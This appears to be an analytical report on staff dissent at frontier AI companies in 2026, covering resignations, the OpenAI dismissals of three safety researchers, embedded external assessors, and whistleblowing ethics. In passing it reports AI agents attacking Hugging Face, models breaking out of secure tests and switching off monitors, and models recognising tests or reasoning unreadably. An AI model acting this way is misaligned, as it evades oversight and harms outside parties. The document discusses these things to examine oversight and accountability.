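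Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would later force the company to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

This is consistent with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, provided he thinks racing is itself irresponsible, even when a company follows its own procedures carefully. His position is close to that of the payday lender's employee whom Widder and colleagues interviewed. A compliance team could not have resolved his objection, because he had no breach to report and Anthropic would have had to change its whole strategy to satisfy him.

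*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

### Colleagues who agreed in public

Unlike earlier resignations over safety at AI companies, Coxon's drew public agreement from senior staff who still worked at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

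Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in his own thread that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. He also mentioned that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure tests, which was already public knowledge.

Marks began by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic, so readers knew that the company had not approved his words. The disclaimer doesn't separate him from his job, since people listened because of it, and it gives him no legal protection. If a contract forbids an employee to reveal something, revealing it in a personal capacity is still a breach. Hubinger's reply was less clear-cut because he gave the 10 per cent figure as his personal view but wrote "we" when he said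 that Anthropic had no plan. A reader could reasonably take the statement about the plan as a description of the company.

Their posts were honest and unusually blunt, but probably not very risky. Hubinger had been saying similar things since at least 2022, according to Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic. On 12 September, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported that Amodei and Altman were also urging caution. An employee who publicly agrees with the chief executive doesn't find out how the company would treat her if she disagreed. A harder test would be a safety researcher's post opposing the release of a particular model that Anthropic was about to sell.

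Hubinger's estimate is not unusual in his field. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified humans losing control of AI as the cause, the typical answer rose to 10 per cent, although one cause can't be more likely than all the possible causes together. The answers evidently depended on the wording of the question, and there is no reason to think Hubinger's figure is more precise.

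Marks also wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported nearly the opposite from employees of several frontier companies, who said that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. Perhaps Marks had senior scientists in mind and the employees in Mills's report meant people who run the business. Neither claim came with figures.

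### A statement that executives signed

In July 2026 employees of several frontier companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

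The statement had 1,171 signatures on 29 July and more than 1,300 by 9 September. OpenAI employees contributed 394, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October. The signatories include:

- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his fellow co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, as well as Jan Leike.
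- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer.
- **Google and Google DeepMind:** Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI division.

It is hard to call signing *Pacing the Frontier* dissent from an employer. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. The statement doesn't ask any company to delay a model, publish a test or change a policy, so no company could refuse it. "A Right to Warn" had only 13 signatories in 2024, but it made four demands of their employers and was far more confrontational. Any dissent in *Pacing the Frontier* was from the US government. President Trump later called proposals for a slowdown a hoax that would help China (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees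 Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

An executive can sign such a statement sincerely while the company keeps racing. Suppose two companies each gain 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race, but if only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together, so they need someone else to hold them both to it. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave this reason in a comment on the statement, writing that nobody was willing to stop alone.

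The same reasoning is convenient for an executive who doesn't want to slow down at all, since signing doesn't oblige the company to do anything until governments agree. Rules that slow everybody can also protect whichever company is ahead. Burke, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, finds that the companies warning that their own systems could endanger humanity also want to shape how governments control AI.

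Dissenters can find a statement useful even when it isn't itself dissent. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge, meaning that people who share a worry also know that others share it. He also said he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved. A researcher who wants her company to design them can now quote her own executives. Nobody knows how many of the signatories would also sign a letter asking their employer to delay its next model, but researchers could learn a good deal about this by circulating one.

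### Warnings to OpenAI's managers

Outsiders rarely see internal objections, but The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (autumn 2026) describes several at OpenAI. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the newspaper, whose reporters saw the messages, the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no security measures (also reported in Business Standard's reprint, autumn 2026).

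OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety reports seriously, has dedicated channels for them and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers find. He accepted that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its research. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, includes his reply.

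The emails are stronger evidence than most accounts of ignored warnings because the employees wrote them before the incident. But journalists went looking for them afterwards. If OpenAI's staff send 40 worried emails a year and 38 concern things that never go wrong, we will read only about the other two. It is also unclear whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. The executives' reason for refusing is more troubling than the refusal itself. They reportedly cited the schedule, much as NASA's managers did the night before the Challenger launch, rather than arguing that the monitoring was good enough.

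Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The staff worried that foreign governments could easily obtain the company's technology. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large collection, so anybody with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI's security became news in October 2026, when US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

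OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls, and that the shared collection doesn't contain model weights. Both replies may be accurate, but a company can secure its models and still leave a great deal of valuable research accessible to too many people.

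These employees wanted OpenAI to keep its secrets better, so safety-minded staff do not always want more openness than their companies do. A researcher can reasonably want stricter controls on code and freer conversation with outside evaluators, but a manager who has heard for years that access is too loose may restrict both.

By late November the disagreement had extended to whether to release the most powerful models at all. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release the unreleased models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story and good evidence that the debate exists, but it is a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and "many" is the sources' own impression.

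OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and pointed out that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's first point is a fair objection to employees who would only stop releases, since OpenAI's agents were an internal system when they attacked Hugging Face.

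### Organising and bargaining power

Staff organise partly in private. *Apocalipse da IA* (Isaac and Conger, 2026), a New York Times story in Portuguese translation, describes conversations about AI risk that spread through the industry after Coxon resigned. A joint statement depends on such conversations, because few people want to be the first to sign. Suppose 100 researchers agree with a letter. One will sign whatever happens, another will sign once one person has, a third once two have, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the first researcher leaves the company, nobody signs, although the other 99 still agree with the letter. Private conversations help organisers find the first few signatories, and senior names reassure the rest.

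Executives have reason to listen to the researchers who are hardest to replace. Curi reports that competition for talent has raised pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company clashed with senior officials.

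Some staff have more of this bargaining power than others. A pretraining researcher whose departure would delay the next model can ask for more than a safety researcher who finds problems with it, unless the company needs the safety researcher's work to release the model. This power may also be temporary. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and a company that needs fewer researchers will have less reason to fear losing them. Staff who want to use their bargaining power to win permanent protections, such as a right to take concerns to an outside evaluator, may do better to ask soon.

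### Whether staff changed company policy

Staff have claimed credit, or received it from others, for several changes, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

| What changed | Why staff may deserve credit | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's president dropped a $25 million political donation | Researchers had openly criticised the group | A public backlash made the donation costly |
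| OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California | Employees say they pushed for this | Rules looked inevitable, and companies wanted to influence them |
| OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security | Staff had warned about security for years | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before |
| Amodei and Altman called for slower development | Coxon and Hubinger had posted days earlier | Their own models had broken out of tests that summer |

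The donation is the strongest evidence of staff influence, because staff objected to a definite plan and the plan then changed. Their influence on the bills is less clear, because OpenAI credits the progress of its technology, and sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to the political backlash.

In the security case, staff had complained for years with limited success before a senior executive reassigned the engineers in August 2026, weeks after the attack. The timing suggests that the attack prompted his decision rather than the complaints, though he may have used the earlier warnings to decide where to start.

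Coxon's post probably affected the timing of the chief executives' statements more than their beliefs, since Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. The post did not cause OpenAI to delay its stock-market debut, since Nolan reported the morning after it appeared that the timetable had slipped towards 2027. But Coxon drew the attention of far more people, as Perrigo (2026) recognises in *The AI Tipping Point*.

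Staff pressure and outside events can also work together. A threat to resign over monitoring would have sounded exaggerated in the spring of 2026, but not after July. Comparing companies could help separate their effects. Meta's models also broke into outside systems. If Meta changed its policies as much as OpenAI did, with less public pressure from its own researchers, the incidents probably mattered more than staff pressure.

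The people most annoyed by the researchers may overstate the researchers' power. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner. There is less sign that the researchers have slowed the training of new models. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated that summer's incidents, but OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. After Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and not to give in to business or political pressure. Anthropic had described a delay to pretraining to Mills, which is some evidence that Amodei meant it. However, the company gave security as the reason and didn't say whether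 its researchers had asked for the delay.

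## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that they had worked within OpenAI's norms, which for Korbak and Balesni meant talking a great deal to people outside the company.

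### The researchers and their work

All three had worked for other organisations that study AI safety, and they describe their careers in the letter they published on 8 October. Korbak wrote his doctorate on using reinforcement learning to align language models and worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. She then co-led its work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a company can safely train or use a model. Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research in 2023 and was one of the first people to notice that models had started to recognise when they were being tested.

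Much of their work concerned chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, and a person or another model can read that text for signs of trouble. If a model writes that it will switch off its monitor, the company can try to stop it. Monitoring works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read. Before they joined OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on this problem with researchers across the industry. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why the company's Astra models had become harder to monitor.

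After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR and that Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Forlini describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team and does not connect her with the investigation.

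### September to November 2026

- 1 September: The news site The Information published an article about a technique behind an Astra model and the security concerns it had raised.
- 10 and 11 September: Balesni wrote on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.
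- 12 September: Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's.
- 1 October: News of the dismissals came out, and OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways" with three people.
- 8 October: The three sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and published it. Each also posted a separate account on X.
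- 9 October: OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.
- 16 November: OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports the September posts. It adds that Wang, responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, had also warned about the danger of racing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak's post is good evidence that he felt free to criticise OpenAI on 11 September, but it doesn't show what his managers thought when they read it.

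### What each side said

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work. Korbak and colleagues argue that METR would not have trusted the company without close communication, and that he made every effort to follow the rules as they stood.

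Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, which required talking to people at other organisations. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, and checked with his managers. He also removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email, according to her post. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting, and that its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

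The three also denied being the source for The Information's article. The article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs, so they saw no reason to have leaked the information. They had heard a rumour that somebody had shared a memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of handling information "outside established company procedures" and mentioned a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers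 say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It praised the researchers' contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas.

Forlini notes that OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons. Companies often say little about dismissals, because the details may be confidential, involve other employees or matter in a lawsuit. But OpenAI had publicly accused the three researchers of misconduct, and without details they couldn't fully answer the accusation and outsiders couldn't judge it.

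This is how the two public accounts compared on 9 October:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was dealing with METR part of Korbak's job? | Yes | It had asked METR to investigate | Apparently agreed |
| Could staff raise safety concerns before the dismissals? | Yes, and OpenAI encouraged it | Yes | Agreed |
| What information was involved? | They describe contacts with METR and others, and one email | "Sensitive information" | Unknown |
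| Had OpenAI authorised the sharing? | They believe it fell within their jobs | It was outside procedures | Disputed |
| Were the rules clear at the time? | Some were still developing | Yes | Disputed |
| Did Wang misuse the executive's email? | No, she opened one message by accident | No public details | Unknown |
| Who spoke to The Information? | Not them, and they don't know who did | No public details | Unknown |
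| Did anyone improperly share a board memo? | They think the rumour rests on a mistake | No public details | Unknown |
| Did safety advocacy play a part? | Balesni believes it did | No | Disputed |

### Careful wording on both sides

Korbak and colleagues write that they don't believe they went beyond their jobs when they dealt with outsiders, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow policy. They could have broken policy even if both statements are true. Balesni's account also implies that he shared material after removing the details he considered sensitive, but a security team might have removed more. If the recipients worked for rival companies, even a harmless-looking description of a training method could have had commercial value.

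OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the three for raising concerns. That could be true even if it dismissed them for how they worked on safety with outsiders. Balesni wrote that he believed they lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Suppose he told another company something that OpenAI wanted to keep secret, because he thought both companies needed to know it to keep their models monitorable. OpenAI could call this a breach of its information policy, and he could call the same conduct putting safety first.

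The letter is more restrained than the posts that accompanied it. It complains about unclear rules and frightened colleagues but does not directly accuse OpenAI of punishing the three for their opinions. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three did make that accusation. Wang wrote that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

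Reports also differ on whether OpenAI linked the dismissals to an evaluator. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said on 1 October that the violations included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later, Forlini wrote that the company had not linked the dismissals to its communication with METR. OpenAI may have meant a different evaluator or become more careful about what it said. If Korbak's account of his meeting is accurate, his manager made the link privately.

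### Reactions

Korbak and colleagues say that talk inside and outside OpenAI about the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. This is plausible, since an employee who doesn't know which conduct led to the three dismissals may avoid anything similar. But the claim is the researchers' impression a week after they lost daily contact with those coworkers. Forlini reports that staff were debating the dismissals, and Mills's sources described other internal disputes in November, so at least some people still spoke. Staff who talk to reporters may still have become more cautious with METR. A count of how often staff consulted evaluators before and after October would be better evidence.

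In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked the company to circulate the letter internally. The letter contains no threat to sue and no request for their jobs back. OpenAI replied that it agreed keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

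A lawsuit could make internal messages public, though California's SB 53 does not protect employees for contacting METR. The Washington Post reported on 30 September, a day before the dismissals became public, that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation was therefore not a reaction to news of the dismissals.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. About six weeks later, METR and Apollo signed new agreements with the company. They evidently still saw a point in working with OpenAI, but that doesn't mean they approved of the dismissals. An evaluator that refused to sign on principle would have lost its chance to examine the models.

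### New terms for outside assessors

OpenAI had begun to set formal terms for assessors before the dismissals became public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September the company published four areas for them to test and seven principles for their work. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 9 October the company said it was finalising contracts. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, named four organisations whose staff would work inside OpenAI.

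| Assessor | What it will study | Size or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings, to help monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitors | One training run at first; the second assessment is only a preliminary agreement |
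| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |

Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's premises and report their conclusions to both the company and the public, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may get, depending on the task: saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. Evaluators could learn much more from this access than from sending questions to a finished model.

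The programme still offers less than Altman's promise of employee-like access suggested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) had recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate serious findings. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks, and METR starts with a single training run. Many safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible assessors when nobody had forced it to. He says OpenAI described the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

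The agreements include rules about the kind of conversation Korbak had with METR. Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that the engineer's own team ignored a monitor's alerts for two weeks. The evaluator can look for the alerts in any logs she is allowed to see, and publish the finding if she confirms it. If she can't see the relevant logs, she has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI could refuse because the story is false, or because it is true and embarrassing. Readers of Apollo's report would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but perhaps not what it was.

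This rule helps employees because it lets them talk to assessors under terms that OpenAI has already accepted, and it prevents an evaluator from publishing a misunderstood remark as fact. But on a small team, a request to confirm the story about the alerts might let a manager guess who had told Apollo about them. OpenAI would have to promise not to try to find out, and staff would have to believe that promise.

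OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work essential. Apollo has much better protection than Betty Dong had when a drug company's contract kept her thyroid study out of print, but readers who can't see the evidence still have to trust Apollo's judgement.

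The terms don't prove that the dismissals made OpenAI more restrictive. The company's September principles already reserved time for fixes before publication, and it may have planned the other limits then. Comparing contract drafts from before and after 1 October would show whether the rules on employee conversations became stricter.

### The position of a technical contact

As a boundary spanner, Korbak faced role conflict, because METR needed frank answers from him while OpenAI needed to control what information left the company. If OpenAI's policies really were changing during the investigation, he also faced role ambiguity. Adams would have expected Korbak's colleagues to distrust him. Some distrust might have been reasonable, since a contact who likes and admires an evaluator's staff may gradually stop noticing how much he tells them.

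Balesni's position was even harder if the people he talked to worked for OpenAI's competitors. An executive's support for cross-company commitments would not necessarily include permission to share a particular document. Role theory offers little help with Wang's case, because she says the reason OpenAI gave her concerned an inbox, not outside contacts.

### Three possible explanations

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules. To test this, an investigator would first want the written policies from before the alleged violations, then the messages and files that the three sent. If OpenAI had told Korbak to send METR's requests through the company's lawyers, and he repeatedly sent internal documents himself, he would have broken a clear rule despite his good intentions. An earlier warning would further strengthen the company's case, as would details of the "pattern" it described, since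 a series of misjudged messages is harder to excuse than one.

Another possibility is that OpenAI began to punish a practice it had previously accepted. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar worry, that conduct the company considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for sudden dismissal. Messages in which managers approved similar sharing would support them, as would evidence that other employees had given evaluators the same kind of material without getting into trouble. OpenAI had tightened its security after the Hugging Face attack, so its tolerance for informal sharing may well have fallen. The company could have had good reasons for a stricter policy and still have failed to tell staff about it.

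The dismissals were retaliation if OpenAI would have kept the researchers had they handled information the same way but been less critical or less insistent about safety. The timing of their posts, within three weeks of the dismissals, is weak evidence of this because so many of their colleagues were also speaking out or had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Stronger evidence would be when the company started its investigation, who asked for it, and whether the people who decided on the dismissals discussed the researchers' opinions.

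Comparing the three researchers with other employees would be especially useful. Suppose 20 people had shared similar material with outsiders without written permission, and five of them were prominent critics of the company. If OpenAI had dismissed three of the 20 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is less than 1 in 100. An investigator who found that all three were critics would have a strong reason to suspect retaliation, but would still have to check whether they had shared more, or more sensitive, material than the others.

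These explanations can overlap and may differ between the researchers. OpenAI might have enforced a real but vague rule against one because an executive disliked his posts, and dismissed another for a clear breach. In Korbak's case, an unclear or changing practice seems somewhat more likely than the alternatives, because he was the official contact for METR and OpenAI was still preparing its contracts with assessors after he left. But this conclusion relies heavily on his own account, and evidence of one clear instruction from his manager could overturn it. There is too little public evidence about Balesni and Wang to favour any explanation.

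The Safety and Security Committee could settle much of this without revealing any secrets. It could ask someone who played no part in the dismissals to read the policies, messages and access records, interview the three researchers, and compare their treatment with that of other staff. The reviewer could then publish answers to a few narrow questions, such as whether a written rule existed and whether managers had approved the sharing. Merck's directors had a former judge review the company's conduct over Vioxx, but his conclusions didn't satisfy its critics. OpenAI would be more likely to persuade people if the three researchers helped choose the reviewer.

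## Arguments about what researchers owe their employer and the public

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers after a breach of trust. An independent reviewer could find out whether they broke a written rule, but not whether they owed the company any loyalty beyond its rules. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether employees owe such loyalty, mostly with engineers and office workers in mind.

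### Whether anyone can owe loyalty to a company

Ronald Duska, a business ethicist, argued in 1985 that employees have no duty of loyalty to their company, not even one that a more important duty could outweigh. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, sets out Duska's two premises: people can owe loyalty only where a relationship calls for them to make sacrifices without expecting a reward, and working for a company isn't that kind of relationship. According to EBSCO, Duska thought the relationship lacked reciprocity because the employer is interested only in profit.

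If Duska is right, a safety researcher who warns the public may break a contract or upset her colleagues, but she can't betray the company. Nor can a researcher who stays silent use loyalty to the company as an excuse.

His first premise is doubtful. Most friends expect something from each other, such as help with moving house, so few friendships could involve loyalty if any expected reward ruled it out. A narrower rule that excludes loyalty only when each favour is paid for would also let some employees count as loyal, since they do things for their company that nobody pays them for.

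Even if Duska is right about companies, employees still owe things to people. A researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement has made a promise, and promises are binding even when made to strangers. Her teammates may also have written down half-formed worries because they trusted her to keep them private. Ewin, in *Corporate loyalty* (1993), argues that loyalty can make this kind of trust possible, though loyalty easily goes wrong. That explains why managers want loyalty, but not why staff would owe it to them.

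A shared mission gives employees a reason to be loyal. *Clearing Up the Egoist Difficulty with Loyalty* (2006) argues that few things can be more ethical than loyalty to shared values. A researcher who joined Anthropic because she agrees with its stated purpose doesn't have to sacrifice her own aims to be loyal. But if the company abandons that purpose, the same values give her a reason to oppose it.

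Kleinig (2026) writes in *Loyalty*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people are mainly loyal to other people and to groups, but usually assume that the group's values fit their own. When they discover otherwise, they have reason to try to change the group or leave it. A loyal opponent can criticise an organisation as long as the criticism is compatible with its best interests. Larmer (1992) goes further, arguing that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer.

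That is easy to accept when a researcher reports a flaw that would have ruined the company, but harder when she wants the company to stop training frontier models. Kleinig would probably regard that demand as closer to revolution than to loyal opposition. She might still be right to call for this. Her promises and her colleagues' trust give her reasons to be careful about how she does so, but those reasons are too weak to justify silence about a grave danger.

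### De George's five conditions

Another business ethicist, Richard De George, proposed a test for when an employee should go public. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives engineering students his five conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior about the threat and her objection, and concluded that he will do nothing effective.
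3. She has tried the other internal procedures, as far as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
5. She has good grounds for thinking that going public will probably prevent the harm, and that the cost of doing so is reasonable.

On De George's account, the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible, and all five together make it obligatory.

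Suppose Nadia is a safety researcher at a company that plans to train a model to do most of its AI research. The project is lawful. She thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people, while her manager puts the chance at 0.1 per cent.

De George's first condition applies only if a project "will" do the harm it describes, and Nadia thinks the project probably won't. It seems reasonable to let the condition cover serious risks as well as certain harms, since nobody would open a bridge that had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, and a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths comes to 100,000 deaths on average. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people also comes to 8,000 deaths on average, and a pessimistic employee could find a chance that small in almost any AI project. The condition would therefore need a minimum probability, which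 De George's list doesn't include.

Nadia can meet the second condition by writing a clear memo, although people could disagree about what counts as "nothing effective". If her manager adds a monitor that she thinks lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 8, he has done something, but most of the danger remains. She may also be telling executives what they already believe, since several have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic.

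The third condition lets her skip steps when time is short. She doesn't have to wait for the board's safety committee if it meets in five weeks and training starts in two. She could also exhaust the internal procedures without anybody reconsidering the risk, because reviewers may check only that the right people made the decision.

If the first condition covers risks, De George would now permit Nadia to go public, even if she couldn't convince an outsider. Kleinig is stricter and thinks a whistleblower needs reasons strong enough to defend in public, because an outside investigation can hurt innocent colleagues. His requirement seems right for disclosing confidential material, especially if it could help somebody attack the company's models, but too strict for stating an opinion. He also asks whether a person's role gives her a special obligation. Nadia's does, since the company hired her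 to judge such dangers, and she can't leave them to others as easily as a recruiter could.

Nadia's case may meet the fourth condition even though no experiment can show that the risk is 10 per cent. Part of her case consists of test results, and the rest is an argument about what a future model might do, on which impartial experts disagree. But an observer doesn't have to accept her figure to think the project should stop. Suppose he would tolerate a risk of one in 10,000. If he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her estimate is right, and otherwise assumes no risk, his own estimate is 1 per cent, which is 100 times his limit.

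That calculation would also work for anyone who makes a frightening claim and sounds slightly credible, so Nadia has to show why her claim should be given even a one-in-ten chance of being true. She would do better to prove something narrower. She might be able to show that the previous model switched off its monitor in three tests out of 1,000, and that the company has no plan to stop the next model from doing the same.

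The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. The public has already heard many warnings about AI, and a rival might go ahead even if Nadia's company stopped. Suppose she thinks that going public has a 2 per cent chance of making the project safe. This is far below "probably", so De George would not require her to do it. But a 2 per cent chance of removing a 10 per cent risk of a million deaths would save 2,000 lives on average. Somebody who thinks we should save as many lives as we can would say she has a duty to go public, even if it ended her career.

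De George's condition sensibly spares people from ruining themselves for almost no benefit. It also excuses silence about dangers too large for one person to stop. If 50 employees each conclude that speaking alone would achieve nothing, none has a duty to speak, even though a warning from all 50 might work.

Nadia's duty also depends on whom she can tell. Giving logs to a newspaper could help attackers and get her fired. A confidential report to a regulator would usually do less harm to everyone, so a smaller chance of success could justify it. She could therefore have a duty to write to the regulator but not to call a journalist.

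### Davis's complicity theory

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory of whistleblowing doesn't fit what we know about whistleblowers. He tested his own theory on Roger Boisjoly's testimony to the Challenger commission, a classic case of whistleblowing that couldn't prevent the harm because the seven astronauts were already dead. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the cases. Boisjoly's evidence could still help prevent a second accident.

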